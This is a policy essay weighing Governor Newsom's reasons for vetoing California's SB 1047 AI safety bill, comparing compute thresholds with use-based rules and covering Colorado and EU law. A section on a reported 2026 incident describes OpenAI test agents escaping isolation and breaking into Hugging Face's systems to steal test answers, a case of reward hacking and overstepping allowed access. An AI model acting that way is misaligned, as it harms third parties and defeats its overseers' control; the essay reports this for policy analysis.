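The law firm Orrick, which has a practice in state legislation, welcomed the veto. It wrote in *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) that the bill's burdens were "untethered to specific, articulated risks", but it too gave no figure for their cost. The description is unfair, since the bill spelled out the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. A fairer criticism would be that the bill's fixed duties did not depend on evidence that a particular model posed those risks.

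The Assembly committee, which favored the bill, called its requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing over $100 million and resembled what the developers said they were already doing. Mowshowitz, also a supporter, conceded that the audit might add real costs. He presumed that a company able to spend $100 million on training could afford it, but said this was outside his expertise.

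Better cost estimates might not have settled the question. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, calls estimates of compliance costs for AI rules "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours that other rules would take, which shows how little evidence was available.

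Mowshowitz proposed looking at share prices instead. On 17 September 2024, the chance of SB 1047 becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the prediction market Polymarket. If investors had expected the bill to seriously damage the AI industry, shares in companies such as Nvidia should have risen, but he saw no substantial movement that day and no major movement on the first trading day after the veto.

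This is some evidence against the gloomiest predictions, but it can't detect a moderate cost. Suppose investors thought the law would cut a company's value by 10 percent. The fall in the bill's chances should then have raised the share price by

(1 − 0.1 × 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × 0.46) − 1 ≈ 2.7 percent

which ordinary trading could partly hide. If they expected a loss of 1 percent, the rise would have been under 0.3 percent, too small to notice. Even 1 percent of a very large company is far more than any plausible bill for auditors. Share prices also say little about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded, and Mowshowitz noted that possible disruption to the supply of quartz for chips complicated the reading after the veto.

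The penalties were milder than "stringent" suggests, because the large fines applied only when there was actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. If a developer skipped an audit and nobody was hurt or endangered, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance and award legal fees.

### The indirect burden

The best argument for Newsom's complaint is that the duties the bill placed on developers could have hurt businesses that had no duties under it. A developer had to take reasonable care over derivatives of its model, including many that other people had modified. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in return for access to the model. A developer worried about being sued would therefore have had to protect itself in other ways, such as screening customers, blocking more requests, charging more or withholding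 the model.

The bill would probably have had little effect on prices. If, for illustration, compliance cost a developer $5 million a year and it passed the whole cost on to 50,000 business customers, each would pay an extra $100 a year. Blocked requests could matter more to a business working in biology or computer security, but a furniture shop would hardly notice them.

Opponents also exaggerated what developers were responsible for. After the Legislature passed the final text, CalChamber (2024) said it would ask Newsom for a veto and claimed that developers would have to "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise", even from derivatives. The enrolled bill required reasonable care, which a developer could take without being able to guarantee that no harm would occur. Mowshowitz argued that developers already had much of this liability, because existing law let victims of a catastrophe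 sue a company whose negligence had caused it. SB 1047 would have added state penalties, a clear role for the Attorney General, and a written protocol that a court could compare with the company's conduct.

The bill could have placed a heavy indirect burden on open-weight models. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who criticized the bill, explained why in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). A company such as Meta can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot keep those refusals in place once it publishes the weights. Since SB 1047 held the original developer responsible for derivatives, Lee thought it came "pretty close" to banning large open-weight models, and he could easily imagine Meta's lawyers advising against releasing any above the thresholds. A few days before the veto, Newsom had spoken of a "chilling effect"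 on the open-source community. Lee wrote, however, that the big companies with closed models already took many of the required precautions and could easily afford the rest.

The bill restricted open models less than Lee's account implies. A developer would not have had to recall weights people had already downloaded, and anyone who fine-tuned the model above the bill's thresholds would have taken on a developer's duties for the new version. The testing rules also gave a developer a way to publish weights safely. The protocol had to explain how tests assessed later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. A developer could have removed the model's refusals itself, tested what the model could then do, and published the weights if the result still posed no unreasonable risk.

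The restriction on open weights would have depended on how dangerous models above the thresholds turned out to be, which nobody knew in 2024. Companies might still have held back harmless models out of caution, because no court had decided what reasonable care meant for published weights, and a company that gives a model away earns little directly from each extra user to offset the legal risk. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, it is not known how Meta's lawyers would have advised the company.

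Newsom's complaint about basic functions has merit for open-weight models, even though the bill never mentioned those functions. A developer cannot limit published weights to harmless uses. If a model could still help someone attack a water system after its refusals were removed, the bill would probably have stopped the developer from publishing its weights. A business could not then have run that model on its own computers to sort customer emails, because of what someone else might have done with it.

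## Would rules based on deployment context prevent catastrophic harm?

Newsom did not describe an alternative to SB 1047's thresholds, but his complaint about deployment suggests one. California would put strict rules on AI systems that work in high-risk environments, take part in critical decisions or use sensitive data, and light rules on all others, whatever the size of the model. The furniture shop's chatbot would face only light rules. Developers could also publish weights freely, since a published model has no deployment context until someone uses it. It is harder to say whether such a law could prevent a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, an article about false claims in the debate, still counts the choice between regulating development and regulating use among the "genuine disagreements".

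### Safety outside the model

Safety engineers traditionally assess a machine in its context of use. They assess a self-driving vehicle, for example, for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, an approach that McDermid, Jia and Habli call "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Most safety work on large language models is "upstream", meaning it examines what a model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Wiener defended SB 1047 as an incentive to reduce risks upstream, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Newsom, in his complaint about deployment, was in effect asking for downstream regulation.

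In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for looking downstream of the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model never processed. To be sure that its model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They make the same argument about biological weapons, where most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

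Suppose a million people ask a model for help with growing cells, and ten of them are planning an attack. Suppose also that a filter based only on their questions flags 90 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so only about one flagged person in 1,100 would be an attacker. A company that knew where each user worked and what materials they had ordered could distinguish attackers from honest users much more accurately.

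Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, which work equally well against emails written by people. DNA synthesis companies that screen their orders provide a similar defense in biology.

Timothy B. Lee drew the same lesson for SB 1047 in his article for Understanding AI. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who, worried about bombs and hidden cameras, requires chip makers to certify that their chips are safe. The law would fail because the same image sensor can go into an ordinary phone or a spy camera. Lee argued that officials need to know whether an AI product can act in the physical world, who its customers are and whether a person oversees its decisions to regulate it sensibly, none of which they can learn from the model alone.

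Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar comparison in TIME while the bill was on its way to Newsom. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, agreed that developers cannot predict every use of their models. She also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, which rules on applications could address, but she did not say that California should regulate applications instead.

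### What a motor doesn't do

The motor in Ng's comparison does the same job in a bomb as in a blender, and whoever builds the bomb still has to know how. A sufficiently capable language model could supply that knowledge or carry out part of the attack itself. One reader of Lee's article replied that regulating only finished systems would be fine if AI will never be more dangerous than computer chips, but that if it might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, its components should have rules more like those for fissile material, which governments control regardless of its intended use.

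The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable models will become. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to think that mid-2025 models were closer to chips, at least for beginners in a biology laboratory. But SB 1047 was aimed at later models, and it required each developer to assess how dangerous its own model was.

Rules about use also depend on someone obeying them. Hospitals and banks will keep records and fear fines, but a person planning mass murder will ignore restrictions on high-risk uses of a chatbot. Making a biological weapon is already a serious federal crime, so also banning the use of AI to make one would deter almost nobody. A deployment rule can help only if it binds a company between the attacker and the model, such as the one running the chatbot.

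A company may describe its product truthfully and still be unable to control how people use it. A general-purpose model in a recipe app can answer chemistry questions unless someone has blocked them. If the law classifies the app by its intended purpose, the app will count as low-risk until someone misuses it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no company between the developer and the user. An attacker can run the model privately and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Lee wrote that nobody ships a bare AI model to consumers, but an open-weight developer comes close to doing so, leaving each user to build a system around the model. Rules for finished systems may come too late in this case, as the reader who replied to Lee pointed out. They may also come too late if someone leaks or steals the weights of a closed model.

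Supporters of the downstream approach have a partial answer. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. Reviewing hundreds of past requests from one account is easier than judging each request as it arrives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes software that would sort a model's answers into risk categories and release each answer only to users whose verified credentials match its category. For example, a university virologist would get help with advanced virology that an anonymous user would not.

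Unlike a rule about hospitals or banks, this context rule could hinder someone designing a weapon. But it works only while the host controls access to the model, so it can't restrict people who have downloaded the weights. The host also has to know which of the model's abilities are dangerous enough to restrict, so it must test the model much as SB 1047 would have required. The paper leaves open how to verify users and how to define the categories.

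Narayanan and Kapoor still want testers to find out what attackers will soon be able to do with models, so that others can prepare. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. Unlike questions about growing cells, complete instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people seem to belong in the same category, because almost nobody has an innocent use for them.

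*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to their essay, concludes that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or setting level, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. That seems right for catastrophic misuse. Most of the defenses may be outside the model, but people can prepare them in time only if someone has tested what the model can do.

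### Newsom's criteria and the bill's harms

Newsom named three features of deployment that SB 1047 left out. A legislature could make each one a legal trigger, but to prevent catastrophic harm, those triggers would have to cover the critical harms in the bill.

Rules for AI in "high-risk environments" could address some catastrophic harms. If a power company lets an AI agent control part of the grid, and the agent causes mass casualties while acting with little human oversight, the danger comes from where the company deployed it. Rules for AI in power stations could require a human operator to approve certain actions, whatever the size of the model. But someone who uses AI to launch a cyberattack on the same grid may run the model on a rented server in another country. The power company could comply with every rule on its own use of AI and still suffer the attack, because the model was never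 deployed in the grid.

"Critical decision-making" usually refers to decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a hospital bed. A chatbot that explains how to produce a nerve agent makes no such decision, and its user has already decided to produce one. The phrase could also cover an agent that chooses its own steps in a cyberattack, but it would then cover nearly everything AI agents do, including booking a flight.

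"Sensitive data" suggests medical, financial and other personal records, and a model does not need these to help someone make a weapon. The criterion would be more useful if it included data on how changes to a virus affect the disease it causes, because a law could then cover the small biological models that SB 1047 missed. Newsom gave no sign that he meant this, and such a law would have to apply when a developer trains a model on the data, before deployment.

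The table applies the criteria to some examples. For the last column, assume that a covered model caused or materially enabled the harm.

| Example | High-risk environment? | Critical decision? | Sensitive data? | Critical harm under SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software misjudges how ill a patient is | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A lender's model unfairly rejects applicants | no | yes | yes | no |
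| An agent controlling a power grid causes mass casualties | yes | yes | perhaps | yes, if its conduct would be a crime |
| A public chatbot helps someone make a chemical weapon that kills thousands | no | no | no | yes |
| A criminal uses a model to do $500 million of damage to a water system | only the target | no | no | yes |
| An agent escapes during testing and criminally does $500 million of damage | no | no | no | yes |

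The criteria work best for the harms in the top two rows of the table, which SB 1047 left to other laws. They cover only one of the four catastrophes clearly. The bill's remaining category, other grave harms of comparable severity, is too open-ended to match with any of the criteria.

Newsom might reply that he was giving examples, and that a good law would have more triggers. California could add one for any system that gives the public expert help with weapons. But this trigger depends on an ability, which a general chatbot would have in every setting, from the recipe app to the hospital. The state would need to test for it, and it would make more sense to test the underlying model once than to have thousands of businesses test their own products.

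### Colorado, Europe and Ball's warning

Rules based on use can also be burdensome. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill, worried that the state would now regulate the businesses that use AI, perhaps by requiring a written assessment for each "high stakes" use. He wrote that in American policy, "high stakes" often means practically everything valuable. Official lists of "critical infrastructure", for example, include casinos and ballparks.

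Ball compared such rules to having to file paperwork with the government every time you wanted to do something new with a computer. He said companies seeking contracts with California already faced something similar, because an order by Newsom required them to document all their uses of generative AI. Newsom objected to SB 1047's strict standards on basic functions, but a use-based law with broad categories could put more paperwork on ordinary businesses than SB 1047 would have. The bill put none on businesses that only used someone else's model. Lee shared some of Ball's concerns and accepted that rules for systems could easily turn out stricter than rules for models.

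Colorado tried this approach in SB 24-205, which its governor signed in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto. The law regulated "high-risk" AI systems involved in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, health care and loans. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and deployers had to run risk-management programs and assess their systems' impact. The governor signed the law with doubts and asked the legislature to revisit it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session and then postponed the law from February to June 2026.

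On 9 May 2026, the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, due to take effect in January 2027. It applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. Those conditions are close to two of Newsom's criteria. The replacement removes most of the old law's general duties to assess and manage risk. Instead, businesses have to tell people about the technology, explain unfavorable decisions, correct errors and let people ask for human review. The replacement is broader in one respect, because it drops exemptions that the old law gave to some federally regulated companies.

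Colorado's experience supports part of Ball's warning. Legislators found the original paperwork too heavy and cut it before any business had to comply. The remaining rules look reasonable for an unfair loan decision, which a lender can explain and reverse, but they would be useless against a weapon. Until 2030, for example, a business will have 60 days to correct a violation before the state can act.

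The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on a list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of water and power networks. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

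These delays show a practical difficulty that Newsom didn't address in his veto message. A law on uses has to define risky settings across much of the economy and then set duties for many thousands of businesses. SB 1047, which never became law, would have applied to a few companies that already knew it would cover them. The delays don't show that use-based rules fail to prevent harm, because neither set of duties has taken effect yet.

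Ng favored narrower rules than Colorado's or the EU's. He praised a bill on non-consensual deepfake pornography that the U.S. Senate had passed, and federal guidance on fake product reviews. Rules like these punish the people responsible for a specific harmful application without requiring other businesses to file anything, which largely avoids Ball's objection. This approach works less well for catastrophes, because the punishment comes after the harm and may not deter someone prepared to kill thousands.

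### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it tested them without the safeguards used in its commercial products.

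One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was newly available to the public, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The agents downloaded some of Hugging Face's source code, but Hugging Face said that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The reported damage was far below the $500 million that SB 1047 required for a critical harm. The incident is still a useful test because it shows which rules would have applied while the danger was developing.

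A law based on Newsom's criteria would probably not have applied to these agents. They ran in a closed test environment, not a hospital or a power station, they made no decisions about anyone's job or loan, and their task did not involve personal records. There was also no customer or product. A legislature could define "deployment" to include running a hacking agent without safeguards inside the developer's own company, and regulating that would be sensible. But the rule would then cover nearly everything a developer does with a model, and it would be strict because of what the model can do.

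In another way, the incident supports the view that safety depends on context. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters that switching off the safeguards was "a human decision". The same model might have been harmless in a properly sealed environment. OpenAI's main remedies, including better isolation, less internet access and more monitoring, change the model's surroundings. But the incident happened in OpenAI's own testing operation, where rules for businesses that deploy AI products would not apply.

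Narayanan and Kapoor also say their argument, which is mainly about people who misuse models, applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a route its developer did not intend. Stealing the answers to a test, as in the break-in, is a clear example of reward hacking. Rick Korzekwa had already warned, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), that many policy proposals ignored the technical realities of creating powerful AI safely. A law that applies only to the finished product does not regulate how it is created.

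### What SB 1047 would have required of OpenAI

Nobody outside OpenAI can be certain whether SB 1047 would have covered these models, because the company does not publish their training compute. If they were below the thresholds and OpenAI had not made them from a covered model, the bill would have required nothing for them.

Even then, the bill's best-known protections would not have applied to the test. The enrolled text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer to assess a model and add safeguards before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. The ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk had the same exception. Some exception was necessary because a developer cannot find out whether a model is dangerous without running it. But this one would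 have let OpenAI test the research model without completing the risk assessment it would have needed for the retailer's refund chatbot.

The word "reasonable" might have narrowed the exception. A prosecutor could have argued that an evaluation is not reasonable if the developer switches off the safeguards and leaves the model a way to reach the internet. OpenAI could have answered that testing a model's full hacking ability requires switching off the safeguards. The bill did not define "reasonable", so a court would have had to decide.

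The duties that began before training had no such exception. During testing as well as afterwards, OpenAI would have had to follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to keep it from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These duties fit the incident much better than any of Newsom's criteria.

The bill's provisions do not fit the break-in perfectly. Its cybersecurity clause covered protecting the model from intruders and did not directly address the model breaking into other people's computers. The duty of reasonable care concerned only critical harms, so OpenAI could have argued that a small break-in was not covered. The state could have replied that a model able to break into a technology company without instructions might also be able to break into a water company.

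SB 1047's reporting rule might have made the most difference. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI's staff had noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the open internet, about six weeks before the break-in. The company later accepted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, and its definition of an incident included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. A report on the May escape would have been due around 29 May, 41 days before the agents' first recorded activity in the break-in, on 9 July.

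However, an event counted as a safety incident only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have decided that agents browsing the web did not meet that standard, and the state would not have known to disagree. A report also might not have prevented the attack. The Attorney General could have asked questions or sought a court order, but he could also have done nothing.

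On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its tests, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He relied on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which depends on a model's size or where it is deployed. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

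Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have entitled him to see the full versions of the safety protocol and the auditor's report on request, as long as the models were covered.

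The possible penalties also differ. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he proves, along with an order to fix the problem. To get $10 million from one defendant, he would have to prove 4,000 violations. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty that large for a first harmful violation involving a model just over the cost threshold.

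## Do the two complaints contradict each other?

Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered too little, because it left out small models, and too much, because it put strict rules on basic functions. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener understood the governor to mean that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Reporters had trouble with the message too. Despite its title, JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* begins by saying that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad".

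### What the critics wrote

Much of the criticism appeared in short online posts, which Mowshowitz collected in his response to the veto. He thought the deployment complaint was wrong but intelligible, since someone could sincerely believe that the state should regulate uses. But he called it "Obvious Nonsense" to reject safety rules for large models because they did nothing about small ones. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill with a lower threshold.

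Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, asked whether a single person in California believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. She accepted that there were reasonable arguments for and against SB 1047 but didn't think this was one of them, because lighter rules for cheaper models keep the field open to startups. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, objected to the procedure, arguing that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough, or that the state could have started with the largest models and added others later.

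Critics also cited Nancy Pelosi's praise for the veto. She thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big technology companies, to dominate AI. Arthur Conmy, another AI researcher, paraphrased Newsom as saying that California also needed to regulate small models and companies, and Pelosi as thanking him for not regulating them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that the bill's drafters had excluded small models in order to exclude small companies, and that Newsom was now calling this a fault. He wrote that, whatever one thought of the bill, California's Democrats were not trying very hard to show that there was "some principle here".

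The economist Samuel Hammond took Newsom at his word and objected to the policy he saw in the message, without calling the message inconsistent. He thought Newsom wanted a law covering all AI models, big and small, and that opponents of SB 1047 would regret turning down a narrow one.

The posts mix three charges that need separate answers. The first is that the two complaints are logically incompatible. The second is that a bill's failure to cover dangerous models is a reason to extend it rather than veto it. The third is that rules for small models would hurt people Newsom had said he wanted to protect.

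### Too narrow and too broad at once

Newsom's two complaints do not logically contradict each other, because they concern different models. His small-model complaint is about models below the thresholds, and his deployment complaint is about models above them. A rule that measures the wrong thing will usually miss some cases it should cover and include others it shouldn't.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A compute threshold covers the 12 largest models. Seven of those are dangerous and five are harmless, so the threshold misses three dangerous models. The table shows what happens if a legislature moves the threshold, abandons it, or finds a better measure.

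| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Lower threshold | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Higher threshold | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Better measure, if there is one | 11 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more harmless ones, and raising it would do the opposite. Lowering it adds 18 models, only two of them dangerous. Someone worried about both problems should therefore want a different measure, such as the one in the fourth row, which covers as many dangerous models as the lower threshold but 19 fewer harmless ones.

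This also weakens Mowshowitz's test. He may well be right that Newsom would not have signed a bill with a lower threshold, but neither would a governor who sincerely held both complaints, because such a bill would have put strict duties on an even larger number of harmless models.

The message gives some support to this reading, because both complaints can serve as answers to the question Newsom introduced them with, as reasons for regulating by actual risk. Lee's view in Understanding AI that regulation should focus on systems would also explain both complaints, since applying a rule to the wrong object can easily lead to both kinds of mistake.

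This argument still doesn't show that another measure would be better, since any imperfect measure will make both kinds of mistake, and Heim and Koessler had acknowledged that compute was a crude one. Newsom also needs a measure that makes fewer or less serious mistakes. Suppose a list of high-risk uses picked out 20 of the 100 models, only four of them dangerous. It would miss the other six dangerous models and burden 16 harmless ones. That is worse than the original threshold on both counts, even though the list was meant to track actual risk.

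The complaints also suggest different replacements for compute. If a small protein model is dangerous because of what it can do, the state should measure abilities. That rule would cover the protein model, but it might also cover the company that supplies a large model to a shop for answering questions about refunds. If the large model is harmless because of how the shop uses it, the state should look at uses instead. A rule based on Newsom's deployment criteria would not cover the shop, but it might miss the protein model.

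Fritz and Rana, the reporters who used customer service as their example, removed this tension by explaining both complaints in terms of use. In the report that Mowshowitz quotes, they wrote that small models sometimes make critical decisions involving power grids or medical records. Their explanation makes Newsom's position more coherent than his own wording does. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might "emerge" as dangerous, and did not mention where anyone would use them. He could reasonably have held that danger depends on both ability and use, but he did not say how a law should combine them.

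### Why veto a bill for covering too little?

The charge about the remedy is much stronger. In the podcast discussion *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that the small-model complaint would, if anything, argue for regulating all models. A veto regulates none of them, and in the table, having no rule misses all ten dangerous models, while the original threshold misses three.

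To decide whether to sign a bill, a governor has to compare it with what will happen if he doesn't. For the original threshold in the example, the comparison is

value of signing = (harm prevented among the 7 dangerous models covered) − (cost of the duties for all 12 covered models) − (harm added by false security)

The three missed models don't affect the first two terms, because the state leaves them unregulated whether or not the governor signs. They can count against signing only through the last term, if the law makes them more dangerous. The five harmless models count against signing because their developers would bear costs that a veto would avoid. So the deployment complaint could justify a veto if those costs were high enough, but the small-model complaint could justify one only with Newsom's remark about a false sense of security.

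Lowering the threshold, as the critics prefer, is not always right either. Suppose that the duties cost $5 million a year for each covered model and that a disaster costs $500 million, the bill's minimum for damage from cyberattacks. For the 12 models above the original threshold, the duties cost $60 million a year, which is worthwhile if they prevent at least 0.12 disasters a year, or about one every eight years. Lowering the threshold adds 18 models and $90 million a year. To justify that, the extra duties would have to prevent another 0.18 disasters a year, even though only two of the added models are dangerous. A legislature could reasonably pass the narrow law and refuse to widen it.

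Once SB 1047 reached his desk, Newsom could not amend it, only sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. But he could have asked for changes earlier. Wiener said in KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was going through the Legislature, although he had met some of the bill's fiercest opponents, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and had made significant changes in response to constructive criticism. Wiener is hardly a neutral witness, but Newsom handled another bill differently that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks, he said he had offered several amendments that its supporters had not accepted.

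Newsom could also have signed SB 1047 and asked the Legislature to add smaller models the next year, as Cohen suggested. The bill already required a state agency to update its compute thresholds, though the fixed cost threshold limited the effect of those updates.

A more charitable version of Newsom's argument is that extending a rule based on the wrong measure only spreads the mistake, so the state should start again. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that "it's too weak" was not the only reason in the veto message and perhaps not the real one. Newsom also objected to selecting models by size and wanted rules aimed at known and demonstrable risks. On that view, a veto makes sense if signing the bill would do more harm than good in the meantime or would block a better law later. His only argument for either claim was his warning that the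 public might feel too safe.

### The evidence for a false sense of security

Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, an article by an opponent of SB 1047, spells out the assumption behind Newsom's warning, which is that people might think models outside the bill were safe. That belief would be a mistake about the law, but it would make people less safe only if it changed what someone did, for example by leading a legislator to drop another bill or a company to stop checking how its customers use a model.

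The example shows how large the effect would have to be. Say each of the ten dangerous models poses one unit of risk, and the duties halve the risk from the seven that the threshold covers. Total risk falls from 10 units to

7 × 0.5 + 3 = 6.5

To cancel that gain, complacency would have to raise the risk from the three missed models from 3 units to 6.5. If the duties reduced the risk from the covered models by only a tenth, the total would fall to 9.3, and a rise from 3 units to 3.7 would be enough. So the more a law reduces risk, the weaker the objection that it creates false security. Andrew Ng, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, argued that SB 1047 would have hurt innovation "without making anyone safer". If he was right, even slight complacency would have left people worse off. But Newsom never claimed that the bill's duties would fail to make large models safer.

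Newsom offered no evidence that SB 1047 would make the public complacent, and wrote only that it "could". Ng, Lee and Dean Ball all welcomed the veto, but their main arguments for it did not depend on public complacency, and none of them produced evidence of it. Opinion polls from the time don't settle the matter, because they measured worry about AI and support for the bill. In 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in their daily lives, according to the Los Angeles Times, so many people were already uneasy. Just before the veto, the AI Policy Institute, which had worked with Ball on neutral wording, found 62 percent support for SB 1047 and 25 percent opposition. To test Newsom's premise, a pollster would have to ask people which models they thought the bill covered, and whether its passage would make them less worried about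 the rest.

This lack of evidence is awkward for Newsom because he set a high standard for others. In the same message, he wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Twelve days earlier, he had said he was trying to separate AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones. Public complacency about small models was a hypothetical risk, and he used it prominently in his case against the bill.

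The premise would also count against laws Newsom accepted. AB 2655, which he signed that September, required online platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label deceptive election content. Smaller platforms were free to leave it up, and by Newsom's reasoning the public might have felt falsely secure about them. He could answer that a platform's size limits how many people a fake video reaches, so the gap in that law matters less. This is a fair distinction, because training compute is a much weaker guide to how many people a model could harm. But it concerns how dangerous the omitted cases are, and gives no reason to think voters misunderstand what a law omits.

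Miller (2025) reports in *Calif. governor signals balancing act for AI regulation by nixing broad proposals* that Newsom signed new AI rules in 2025, covering subjects from the most powerful frontier models to companion chatbots. They included SB 53. If special rules for the largest models give the public a false sense of security about small ones, SB 53 should do the same. Newsom might have changed his mind, or thought that the law's lighter duties were worth the risk. Either way, he evidently did not think this risk ruled out every law of this kind.

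False security would most plausibly do harm through politics. Legislators who have passed one AI safety law may feel they have dealt with the subject, and voters may stop asking for more. Cohen's proposal assumes instead that a law on large models would be a first step towards a broader one. *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a forum post by a supporter of the bill, predicts that the veto would do the political damage, because rejected bills often disappear and other states could not copy a law that California had not passed. The first fear did not come true, since the Legislature sent Newsom SB 53 a year later. But that does not show what would have happened if he had signed SB 1047, so it remains unclear which choice would have slowed later legislation.

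### Small models and small companies

The remaining charge depends on what Newsom had said before the veto. On 17 September 2024, he spoke at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he worried that SB 1047 would have a "chilling effect" on AI development. He said he did not want California to lose its dominance of the field, and warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly affect the state's competitiveness. He also spoke of a deep sense of responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

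Mowshowitz took the remark about a chilling effect as concern for "the little guy", and found it absurd that Newsom then refused to sign the bill because it did not apply to the little guy. But the law firm Covington & Burling quotes Newsom as worrying about the chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". The emphasis on small businesses came from other opponents of SB 1047. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, predicted a chilling effect on AI investment and on "small business entrepreneurship", and Pelosi praised the veto in similar terms.

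Even so, the difference between startups and open source does not resolve the conflict between Newsom's complaints. Ball told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the open-source coalition included academics, startups and their investors, and that startups believe they need open models to succeed. Many open models are also small. SB 1047 could have discouraged a company like Meta from publishing its largest model, but a law that put the same duties on small models would have affected far more open-source developers, so if Newsom wanted such a law, he was asking for a broader form of the effect he had warned about.

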